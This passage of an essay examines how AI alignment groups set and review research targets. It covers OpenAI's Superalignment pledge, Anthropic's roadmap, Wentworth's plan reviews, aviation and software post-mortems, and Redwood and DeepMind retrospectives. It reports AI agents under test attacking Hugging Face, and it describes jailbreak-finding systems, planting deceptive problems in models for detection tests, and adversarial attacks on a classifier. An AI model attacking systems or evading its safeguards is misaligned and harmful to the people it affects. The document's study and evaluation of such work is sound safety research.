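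Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to 20%. They said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra computing, and one said this held back its more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the trouble began, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

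Even with the company's records, it would be hard to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then. One source said that nobody ever told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year with most of the computing power in the fourth. When the team closed after ten and a half months, it should have received about 17% on the first reading, 4% on the second and less than 2% on the third. OpenAI had also dedicated the computing power to the problem and not only to this team, which it called its "chief basic research bet", so other teams could in principle still use the rest by July 2027.

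That is also the deadline for solving the problem, so OpenAI hasn't missed it. But closing the team makes success less likely, and the company changed its emphasis at the same time. Kahn reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, described an approach that relied much more on testing models in development than on theories of how to make future models safe.

### Automated researchers in 2026

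In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study relevant to the team's aim, in which automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. This is evidence that AI can do some alignment research. But working on a failure that someone has already identified is easier than finding failures nobody has noticed, and a superintelligence might have many of those.

A month later OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could speed up work on making models more capable as easily as work on alignment.

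OpenAI's intern goal was specific enough for the company to measure, but the company graded itself. Its Superalignment goal can be met only if outsiders agree that it has been, but it specifies nothing they could measure.

### Interpretability by 2027

Anthropic's best-known research target concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, dates the essay to 24 April 2025.

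Almost every word of the goal is open to interpretation. "By 2027" could mean the start or end of the year. "Reliably" could mean 70% of the time or 99%. "Most" could refer to kinds of problem or to individual cases, and if a few trivial problems are very common, a method could detect most cases while missing everything dangerous. In the same essay, Amodei bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years, so by 2035 at the latest. Either the company's goal was much more ambitious than his forecast, or it meant less than it seems to.

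The target's wording also changes as people repeat it. In Gülen's summary, the goal is for Anthropic to reliably detect most model problems, which the company could do by testing how models behave, without looking inside them.

*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post partly prompted by the essay, could turn out to be right even if the goal it seems to contradict is met, because a method that detects nine out of ten kinds of problem might still miss deception. The post's author first read the essay as claiming that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, and later added a correction because the essay doesn't explicitly claim this. If a careful reader can misread the essay, Anthropic and its critics could easily disagree in 2027 about whether the goal was met.

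### Wentworth's yearly reviews

John Wentworth has published an alignment research plan and reviewed it every year since. He studies natural abstractions, which are summaries of the world that any intelligent observer would find useful. His standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules soon wipe out almost all information about where each one started, so even a superintelligence would describe the gas by its energy, volume and number of molecules. If neural networks also use such summaries, a theory of the summaries should help researchers interpret the networks.

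In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth gave himself a better than even chance of solving alignment in time. He expected the field to agree on its basic questions and tools within about five years. He also hoped that efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions would be ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022.

A year later he admitted in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) that the algorithms "basically didn't happen". He and a colleague had tried and failed to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid. A more limited experiment on an image-generating network worked quite well. He had spent much of the year on conferences and training other researchers.

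Yet he thought the plan as a whole was going "pretty well", because progress felt in line with his unpublished estimate that it would take eight years. Others could check only the target he had missed. He mentioned one warning sign, that theory was moving faster than he had expected and practice more slowly, which could mean that the theory was becoming detached from reality. He judged the gap too small to worry about, but didn't say how large a gap would worry him.

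The theory remained hard to apply. Around the start of 2024, Wentworth and a collaborator spent three to four months trying to build an image editor from it. The editor didn't work well, and they learned so little that they came to see the project as a serious mistake. By the end of that year, Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on its questions and tools, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. Few researchers publicly downgrade their own plans this clearly.

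*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) is harder to grade. Wentworth reports that his main focus is now finding the "next foothold", the next central piece of mathematics. He lists the open problems in detail but sets no dates, and he doesn't revisit his estimate of eight years, half of which had passed. In the comments, a reader who had followed the earlier work doubted that the work was making much progress relative to how close Wentworth had said he was.

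Wentworth might object to being graded against announced targets. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he says he treats a plan as one possible path and works on obstacles that many plans would have to overcome. This is a sensible way to choose problems, but it makes failure harder to see, because an obstacle can stay important however little progress he makes on it. He could make failure easier to see by predicting which obstacle he will remove by the next review.

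Even so, readers can judge his agenda only because he keeps writing these reviews. One reader said such reviews were "sorely lacking" elsewhere. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, also reviews his past work and sets out his plan for the coming year in *My AGI safety research* (2025).

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

In February 2026 Anthropic began to publish dated goals for security, preventing misuse, alignment and policy. Anthropic (2026) hopes that publishing them will act as a "forcing function" on departments that have to work together. The company also intends to avoid weakening a goal just because it can't meet it. When a goal ends or changes substantially, the company archives the old wording, the due date and its own assessment in *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026).

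The clearest success is in preventing misuse. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks that get past its models' filters. It aimed to have an internal method by January 2027 that was at least as good as all these people combined at finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons filters. In October 2026 it reported that an automated system had beaten the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took one to two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks to months.

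This is a good target because it specifies a rival and a way to compare. The result is still a little narrower than the goal, because the comparison covered only filters against biological weapons. The 24 comparisons came from eight questions, each tried on three generations of filters, so they are not 24 independent tests. Anthropic also decided by itself that it had passed, although it plans to publish more details.

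The alignment goal, due on 1 October 2026, went less well. It called for Anthropic to check a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with Claude's Constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic would also assess its models' alignment and test its own arguments that they were safe. On 19 October it retired the goal without a replacement, while it reconsiders which alignment goals are most effective.

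Anthropic says it tested its safety arguments "not as extensively as we had intended". It also stopped routinely checking training data for conflicts, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. That may be a sensible reason to stop, but checks that can't detect conflicts would also have found nothing. Anthropic could test this by secretly adding conflicting examples to the data and seeing whether the checks or the existing reviews caught them.

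The assessment is vaguest about interpretability. Anthropic had aimed for interpretability that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". In October it reported that evidence from interpretability appears in all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. This shows that the company uses interpretability, but not that it found anything that other tests would have missed. None of the roadmap's current goals concerns interpretability, so readers can't use the roadmap to follow progress towards the 2027 target.

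### How the targets turned out

The table gives the position in October 2026. It includes two security goals from the roadmap because they show how targets change.

| Target | Announced | Due | Outcome | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2023 | July 2027 | Open; team disbanded in May 2024 | Nobody yet |
| Dedicate 20% of the computing secured by July 2023 to that problem | July 2023 | July 2027 | Open; the team received far less | Unnamed sources, through Kahn |
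| Interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" | April 2025 | "By 2027" | Open | Nobody named |
| Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions | 2021 | Mid-2022 | Missed and acknowledged | Wentworth |
| A shared set of questions and tools for the alignment field | 2021 | About 2026 | Hope largely abandoned by the end of 2024 | Wentworth |
| Solve alignment in about eight years | 2022 | About 2029 | Not mentioned in the 2025 review | Nobody |
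| Find jailbreaks as well as all paid outsiders together | February 2026 | January 2027 | Met early | Anthropic |
| Check training data and models against Claude's Constitution | February 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired | Anthropic |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need | April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" | Anthropic |
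| Prototype of "provable inference" | April 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Met, under a broader name | Anthropic |

Most of the verdicts come from the people who set the target. Such verdicts can be honest, as Wentworth's are, but an outsider usually has no way to check them.

Revising a target before its deadline deserves more credit than revising it afterwards. Anthropic postponed its study of a secure research environment ten days before the deadline, and explained that it had moved the people to more urgent security work. It revised its "provable inference" target only after the deadline. The original aim was a technique for proving that a model's output came from a particular set of weights, the numbers that define the model. Anthropic built a prototype that checks this, but now prefers the term "inference verification" because "provable" suggests a narrower approach than it thinks necessary.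 The prototype may be just as useful, but the company's report doesn't make clear whether it achieved proof.

A target is hardest to judge when the researcher says nothing more about it. Wentworth may still believe his eight-year estimate, or he may have dropped it and seen no reason to say so. A group can avoid this ambiguity by listing every open target in each yearly review, even if the entry is only "no change".

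### Do public targets encourage easy ones?

A group that expects outsiders to grade it has a reason to promise little. Anthropic's roadmap offers some support for this worry. One of its first goals was to write an internal report about how long the company keeps customers' data. Anthropic was "highly confident" that it would finish the report, and did so three days early. Another goal is to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development by January 2027 or explain why it decided not to, so Anthropic can fail only by publishing nothing.

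The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts aspirational goals alongside firm commitments, but argues that Anthropic no longer has any firm commitments. If he is right, Anthropic risks little by setting an ambitious goal, because nothing in particular happens if it misses the goal.

Outsiders should judge a target by how much it reveals about whether the agenda is sound. A target that almost any agenda would meet reveals very little. Suppose an agenda has a 50% chance of being sound, and that a sound agenda would meet a harder target 60% of the time, while an unsound one would meet it 10% of the time. Meeting the target raises the chance that the agenda is sound to 86%, and missing it lowers that chance to 31%. Outsiders therefore learn far more from the harder target, even though a sound agenda would miss it 40% of the time.

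Groups should publish a probability with each target. Anthropic comes close by stating "moderate" or "high" confidence. If one group met all ten of its 95% targets and another met five of its ten 50% targets, a funder could tell from the probabilities that the first had taken few risks and that the second had forecast just as well while attempting more. A group might understate its chances to look bold, so an outsider should also estimate them before the work starts.

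Groups that stopped announcing targets could still choose easy ones in private. When targets are public, others can at least point out that they are easy.

### Rewriting the interpretability target

Anthropic has already run an exercise that could make its 2027 target checkable. Amodei describes how a "red team" deliberately gave a model a problem, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" tried to find out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. But this doesn't show that they needed the tools. A version that an outsider could judge might read as follows:

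- By 31 December 2027, blue teams with interpretability tools will reliably detect at least six of ten kinds of problem in versions of Anthropic's most capable public model.
- An outside institute chooses the ten kinds, including three kinds of deception, and keeps them secret from the blue teams. Its own red teams plant each kind in ten copies of the model and leave another twenty copies unaltered.
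- "Reliably" means finding the problem in at least eight of the ten copies. A finding counts only if someone who hasn't seen the answer can match the blue team's description to the right kind.
- The blue teams may report a problem in at most two of the unaltered copies.
- Other teams, equally skilled and with the same amount of time, work on the same copies but can only test how the model behaves. At least two of the six kinds must be ones that these teams don't reliably detect.
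- The institute publishes the results whatever they are, with the three kinds of deception reported separately.

A method that finds a given kind of problem only half the time has about a 5% chance of finding at least eight out of ten, so it would almost never do so for all six kinds. Using five copies of each kind, with a pass mark of four, would halve the number of altered models, but the same method would then have a 19% chance of passing on any one kind.

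Anthropic might reasonably object that six kinds are too many or that 120 copies cost too much, and it could change the numbers before the institute chooses the problems. The test also covers only problems that people know how to plant, so, like the probe project, it has difficulty with models that learn to deceive by themselves. If the blue teams passed, Anthropic could claim that interpretability detects most planted problems. That is less than the original target seems to promise, but an outsider could confirm it.

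## Reviewing a failure without assigning blame

If the probe misses its target, nobody will know more about why than the five researchers who built it. They will probably be less open if an honest answer could lose them their next grant. Aviation and the software industry have had this problem for decades, and both try to separate finding out what happened from deciding whether to punish anyone.

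### How aviation separated learning from punishment

In 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. AVweb's *ASRS* identifies the other airline as United, which had warned its own pilots but had no way to share the warning with TWA.

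The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It originally promised to take no disciplinary action over incidents that people reported within five days. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it concluded that people would report more if someone else received the reports. That August it agreed that NASA would run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

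The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name on it. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It then deletes anything in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for these reports or use them against anyone.

The FAA may still hear about a violation from another source. It can then record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

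- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person reported it to NASA within ten days.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached. Even after an accident, though, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the cause, and a separate agency, the FAA, decides on penalties.

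The system's director told the NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the system had received a million reports in 36 years without breaching anyone's confidentiality. She said the reports led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation at critical points in a flight. NASA (2017) describes the system as a way to detect weak signals and generate hypotheses. It can't measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report.

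### The software post-mortem

A post-mortem is a written account of a failure. The software industry's best-known version comes from the first edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, a handbook on keeping large online services running that the company has since completely rewritten. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, one of its chapters, and a later workbook chapter with the same title describe the procedure:

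1. Before anything goes wrong, the team agrees which events require a post-mortem, such as any loss of data or an outage above a certain length. Anyone affected can also ask for one.
2. After the event, one person takes charge of the document. It begins with a summary, the damage and a timeline. In an example that Medrano Llama (2022) reproduces, a search service for Shakespeare's works was down for 66 minutes and lost an estimated 1.21 billion queries.
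3. The team looks for contributing causes. It assumes that everyone meant well and acted correctly on the information they had, and asks why that information was wrong or incomplete.
4. Each follow-up action gets an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that someone can verify.
5. Senior engineers check whether the draft goes deep enough into the causes and whether the actions fit them. The team then shares it as widely as possible.

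Google's workbook chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, applies this to a real case. A Google program erased the disks of retired machines. Part of the process failed, and when engineers reran it, the list of machines to erase was empty. A bug made the software treat an empty list as "no restriction", and within minutes it had erased every machine of the same type as the retired ones worldwide.

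Google presents a bad post-mortem of this event next to a good one. The bad version blames one engineer alone and proposes to "make humans less error-prone". The good version's proposals include an alert that goes off when more than a set share of the machines disappears. A similar incident happened three years later, but Google reports that the earlier fixes had made it much less severe.

Google also rewards people for handling mistakes well. At a company meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his software release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it. He received two bonuses from colleagues and applause from an audience of thousands.

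### Evidence that reviews help

Google says its post-mortems have led to fewer outages, but gives no figures. The best evidence comes from experiments on debriefs, in which people discuss a recent task and how to do better next time. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples and found that performance was on average 0.67 standard deviations higher with a debrief than in the comparison condition.

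The paper reports this as a 25% improvement. If scores follow a bell curve, an average team with a debrief would do better than about 75% of teams without one. The 25% seems to be this rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile, because the paper's other percentages fit the same conversion. It doesn't mean that scores rose by 25%.

The effect falls to 0.54 without three unusually large results. It was also smaller when researchers measured performance objectively (0.58) than when people rated it (1.07). Many studies didn't assign people to debriefs at random. An evidence summary by ACU, an Australian university, rates the quality of this analysis as modest, partly because the results varied widely between studies.

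Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, combined 61 studies and found a larger effect of 0.79. But their measures included more than task performance. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary for child welfare agencies, they also covered attitudes (such as satisfaction and confidence), knowledge, and processes (such as communication). A team could feel more confident after a debrief without doing better work.

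The two analyses differ on who should lead the review. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found a larger effect with a facilitator (0.75) than without one (0.25), although very few samples lacked one. Keiser and Arthur found that reviews of a whole team's performance worked best when the team itself led them. They also found that objective records, such as video, made reviews more effective. The probe team's forecast log is such a record.

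Most of this evidence comes from settings very different from research. In 40 of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples the task was simulated, and the average debrief took 18 minutes. A medical team that practises resuscitation can try again the same afternoon, but the probe team may never build another lie detector. The analysis also doesn't show that avoiding blame matters, because it included only debriefs that were meant to be non-punitive.

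Critics often say that post-mortems pile up without changing anything. Google has stored thousands of them since 2009 and shares this worry. It warns that teams often forget follow-up actions that nobody formally tracks, and that many actions go unfinished when people are rewarded only for writing the post-mortem. Twice a year it sets aside a week for completing these actions and gives small prizes to the engineers who close the most. The prizes could encourage engineers to choose easy actions, so the number closed is less informative than whether similar failures keep happening.

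### What carries over to research

A failing research agenda may decline for years and has no earlier working state to restore, unlike an outage, which starts at a particular time and ends when the service works again. A research team therefore needs a different trigger for a review, such as a missed target or a kill criterion that ends the work. The review's timeline can begin with the first result that cast doubt on the central claim, even if nobody considered it important at the time.

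Google reviews an outage to prevent it from happening again, but a funder of risky projects expects most of them to fail. Reviewers of a failed research project should instead work out how much earlier the team could have known that it was failing, and what kept the team from finding out.

A blameless review starts from the assumption that everyone acted correctly on the information they had, which is the hardest part to transfer to research. A research project may fail mainly because one senior person had good information and judged it badly. If reviewers can't mention this, they will mostly list minor procedural causes. They can record what the person decided, what evidence was available and why nobody objected, without deciding whether the person is a good researcher.

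The FAA's rules help here because they exclude incompetence from the waiver. A funder still has to decide whom to support next, but it should make that decision separately from the review and look at several projects, since one failed project is weak evidence about anyone's judgement. It could promise in the first month not to use the review in that decision. That promise is weaker than the FAA's, because the funder will have read the review and can't forget it. The outside researcher could at least keep the interview notes to herself.

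Anonymity hardly works in a small field. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among more than 60,000 reports a year, but everyone in the field will know who led the probe project.

### The probe project's review

Suppose the probe passes its month-twelve test by catching 63% of lies, but catches only 71% in the final test. The outside researcher starts the review that week, and the five team members correct her draft.

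| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | 71% of lies caught at 1% false alarms in month eighteen, against a target of 95% |
| Owner | The outside researcher |
| Damage | The team learned in month sixteen what it could have learned by month six, so it spent up to 50 person-months on a recipe that was very unlikely to reach the target |
| Month 1 | The team agrees to collect lies from several models |
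| Month 4 | Two forecasts made with 80% confidence fail, one about an unseen topic and one about a second model |
| Month 5 | The leader blames a narrow range of writing styles; the team adds more data and forecasts 80% again |
| Month 11 | An outside critic suggests training a probe directly on the "unseen" topic to find the best score the recipe could reach |
| Month 16 | The team runs this test, and the probe catches only 76% of lies |
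| What went well | The team checked its labels in month three and compared the probe with a simpler method from the start |

The leader's explanation in month five was a poor judgement because, by the team's own figures, the two failed forecasts had already made its central claim unlikely. The reviewers say so, then ask why four colleagues went along with the explanation. They had all heard it before they made their next forecasts, and nobody wanted to be the first to disagree.

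| What made the error likely | Action | Owner | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody was responsible for collecting lies from several models, and one model wrote 85% of them | Give each pre-mortem remedy an owner and a date | The team leader | Her next project plan lists both |
| The team discussed the failed forecasts before making new ones | After a failure that bears on the central claim, everyone forecasts again separately before any discussion | The researcher who keeps the log | The log template requires separate entries |
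| The team could choose when to test a critic's objection, and put it off for five months | The outside researcher sets the date for any test that takes less than a month | The funder | The standard contract includes this rule |

The project is over, so all three actions apply to later work. The team may split up, and then nobody will check whether anyone finished the actions. The funder should therefore keep the list and review it before it next gives money to any of the five.

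### Who writes the review, and what it leaves out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face published a post-mortem that month. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page post-mortem, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Readers could therefore compare accounts from the company responsible, the company it harmed and outside researchers.

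OpenAI's report (2026) has several of the parts that Google recommends. It includes a table of key events and a plan of action, and the company admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Forlini points out that the report omits the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, and finds it notably less technical than Hugging Face's version.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent only six days in total at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had asked for the analysis and restricted it to the events of one week. The researchers state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement is useful in any outside review, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the company cut something that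 mattered.

A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants future investigations to go further by looking for root causes in a model's training and asking whether the company's planned fixes address them, which could take weeks or months.

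A laboratory could write the same kind of document about a research programme. Of the laboratory documents described so far, Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its work on sparse autoencoders comes closest, because it explains what the team tested, what it found and why it lowered the work's priority. Anthropic's archive of retired safety goals adds deadlines and the company's own assessments. But neither includes both a timeline of decisions and follow-up actions assigned to named people. A post-mortem on OpenAI's Superalignment team would need both, along with a record of how much computing power the team requested and received, and which experiments it couldn't run as a result.

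## What alignment groups' published retrospectives say

A useful retrospective gives the original target, the evidence of failure, when the team noticed it, the causes and what changed afterwards. Few published accounts of alignment work include all five. Two of the fullest come from Redwood Research and Google DeepMind.

### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes Redwood's attempt to build a system that, as far as Redwood could tell, never continued a story with someone getting injured. The team chose injuries arbitrarily. It wanted a simple task on which people without special training could recognise a failure, so that it could push for a level of reliability that machine-learning researchers rarely study.

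A language model trained on fan fiction generated a fourth sentence to follow three existing ones. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced or worsened an injury. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. Contractors then wrote passages containing injuries that the classifier missed, first by hand and later with a tool that suggested word changes to lower the classifier's estimate. The team retrained the classifier on these examples, a technique called adversarial training.

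Before any adversarial training, the filter cut the share of sentences containing an injury from 2.4% to about 0.003%, with a threshold so strict that it rejected a third of all proposed sentences. After adversarial training, the measured rate was 0.002%, but the error bars were too large to show an improvement. The clearest benefit of adversarial training was that contractors with the tool needed about 26 minutes to find a failure instead of 13.

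Redwood Research announced these results in May 2022. That September, it wrote in a follow-up that the project "fell well short" of its target and that the first post's tone had been too positive. It added a notice to the first post saying so.

The follow-up also reported that one researcher took about 40 minutes to produce a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The classifier had also learned little from the contractors' work. With the cut-off at 50%, which was much looser than the real filter's, it passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held back for checking, although most examples of this kind did contain an injury. An informal experiment had suggested that the tool made contractors ten times faster, but a later comparison found that it made them twice as fast at finding mild failures.

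Redwood's own choices could explain the result, so it did not claim to have shown that adversarial training doesn't work. It had told contractors to get the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline injuries, and the classifier had few blatant ones to learn from. It had retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the final version of the tool, which let them repeat the same tricks. The task was also a poor model of the danger. A classifier could fail just because it didn't understand a sentence, whereas Redwood was mainly worried about capable systems that cause harm deliberately.

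The team could have found some of these problems earlier by checking how much the classifier had learned from the roughly 1,500 examples that contractors wrote by hand. This might have shown that the classifier needed a larger model or different data.

The 0.003% failure rate also came from just two failures in a test of about 100,000 sentences, and the team would have needed more than a million labelled sentences to tell reliably whether adversarial training had halved it. The team could have calculated this as soon as it had results for the first classifier, and then chosen a harder task or relied on deliberate attacks from the start.

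Redwood could have seen the fault in the task without running any experiments. It says that using a much bigger model would have improved its results but taught it little about alignment. Before starting a project, a team can look for this kind of fault by listing the ways it might hit its target and asking what each would prove.

Redwood moved to simpler tasks that a computer can check, which give much faster feedback. It remained excited about adversarial training and did not say what result would change its mind. One reader later praised the follow-up and had the impression that Redwood had not overstated its results in this way since. This impression is some evidence that writing the account changed Redwood, but it doesn't show that other groups ran their projects differently.

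### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's March 2025 retrospective covers sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a few components. Much of the field had invested in them, but ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better in the team's test.

Smith and colleagues trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test included new jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The linear probe's AUC was 0.999.

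The team had predicted that a detector built from a few autoencoder components would cope better with unfamiliar prompts because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns, but it coped worse. One reason may be that the autoencoder discards useful information. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

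This result made the team less sure of its own test. "Harmful intent" might not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder could do worse than a linear probe. Or the autoencoder might have missed the relevant concepts, which better training could fix. The team would have learned more if it had decided beforehand how to interpret a worse score than the probe's.

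The autoencoders' one success was revealing that only the harmless training prompts included questions, so a detector could get a good score by looking for question marks. Fixing this flaw also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. Kantamneni's team found that simpler methods could also catch such flaws. The team writes in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that it "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes its negative result more convincing.

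DeepMind could have run its test before 2025. The test required a model with nine billion parameters, about 9,000 prompts, and autoencoders, a set of which the team had already released. Anyone with the same materials could have compared the autoencoders with a linear probe.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, later reported an even more basic test, using artificial data with known components. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of these components, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce its input fairly well without finding the components it is meant to find. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activations, but a failure like this would have been a good reason for caution before researchers put years of work into the method.

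DeepMind's team turned to comparing models, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason in writing. It said it might return to autoencoders if someone found an especially important and tractable research direction or made major progress on their core flaws. It has since moved towards problems with measurable proxy tasks.

Other researchers did respond to the negative results. The 2026 paper cites the growing number of such results as a reason to test whether autoencoders find meaningful components at all.

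### Smaller accounts

*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes a programme that tried to get people to work on the hard part of alignment for up to five weeks. The programme attracted 298 applicants, about half of them with PhDs, but only about 15 took part. The organiser had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, which meant all of them, and nobody else on the team could write it. The software for reviewing applications took days to fix, and the research guides were much harder to write than expected. The programme started two weeks late.

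At 20 minutes each, 298 replies would take about 100 hours. The organiser could have found this out by answering ten applications as a trial before making the promise. Next time, the organiser plans to offer feedback to only 50 people, review applications by hand and allow at least three months to prepare. A reader suggested starting on time and sending feedback to rejected applicants a month after the programme.

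These lessons are useful for running an event, but they provide almost no evidence about whether five weeks of ambitious research can produce anything, because so few people tried it.

An independent researcher who blogs as Boris the Brave published *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) while on sabbatical. In one project, they investigated whether language models multiply numbers using a trick similar to the trigonometry the models seem to use for addition. The researcher describes having "failed fast, and moved on", so these projects probably wasted little time. But the post includes only projects that "still have something to say", so readers can't tell what share of their projects failed.

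*Retrospective* draws lessons from the failure of the alignment startup AISafety.com. Steven Byrnes's latest yearly review, *My AGI safety research*, describes slow progress rather than failure. He spent 2025 applying his earlier work on the neuroscience of social instincts to alignment, which he compares to wading through waist-deep mud.

### Comparing the accounts

| | Injury classifier | Sparse autoencoders | Five-week programme |
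|---|---|---|---|
| Original target | A system that never writes an injury, as far as the team can tell | A method that can compete with simpler ones on a useful task | Serious attempts at the hard part of alignment |
| Evidence of failure | Random sampling and deliberate attacks still found injuries | Linear probes did better, and other groups had negative results too | About 15 of 298 applicants took part |
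| When noticed | Acknowledged four months after the first post | During the comparison; no date for the first doubts | No date given |
| Causes given | Borderline examples, too little retraining, an unsuitable task | Several possible causes, none confirmed | Too many promises and too little preparation |
| What changed | Simpler tasks with faster feedback | Other kinds of interpretability research | Fewer promises and a longer lead time |

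The accounts are weakest on when the failure became visible. None gives the date of the first result that should have worried the team, so readers can't calculate how much time an earlier test would have saved. That date would be more useful to a researcher planning a similar project than another paragraph about causes.

Redwood and the programme's organiser both mainly blame mistakes they could correct. They could test these explanations by stating in advance what a second failure would mean, then correcting the mistakes and trying again.

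### Wentworth's verdict on the field

John Wentworth's 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* is a post-mortem on the whole field, which he thinks mostly works on easy problems instead of important ones. He refers readers to other essays for the argument behind that claim and concentrates on explaining how the field came to be this way.

His main explanation is selection. Suppose Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge for a few months, realises she is making no progress and switches to another field. Bob works on debate, produces something small but tangible, and continues. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress, but not whether his progress matters.

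Differences in dropout rates can change what a field works on. If 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year 60% of the first group and 20% of the second give up, about 6 people will still be working on hard problems after three years and 51 on easy ones. Nearly 90% of those left will be working on easy problems, even if nobody has made a bad decision. As Wentworth acknowledges, this doesn't show that the easy problems are the wrong ones.

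This result is uncomfortable for anyone who recommends kill criteria, because Alice did what a good criterion would have required. If every funder ends projects that show no progress, hard problems will lose their researchers first. A funder can reduce this effect by paying Alice to try another approach to the same problem after her first one fails.

Wentworth's second explanation is that researchers flinch from the hard part of a problem. They glimpse it, see no way to begin, and return to something easier, then invent a justification afterwards. He blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs for attracting students without enough technical background. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc into a mostly separate community.

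One later reviewer called parts of the essay insightful, including its account of recruitment, but thought researchers could also do excellent work by following well-developed curiosity. Another called it unhelpful overall, saying that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of researchers in MATS, a training programme, and that much of what he criticises is people sensibly prioritising problems they can solve. This reviewer thought Wentworth was mostly complaining that other researchers don't share his taste for approaches resembling physics.

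Outsiders could test part of the explanation by asking judges who don't know the outcomes to rate old proposals for difficulty and importance, then checking which projects continued. If hard, important projects ended no sooner than easy ones, selection would be a poor explanation.

A commenter on Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* adds a cause that he left out. When MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach resembling MIRI's was doomed. If the commenter is right, they concluded much more than the evidence supported, since MIRI didn't know why its project had failed.

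### Ngo's verdict on the field

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that the alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities but mostly did the opposite. He blames the pursuit of prestige and power more than a preference for easy problems.

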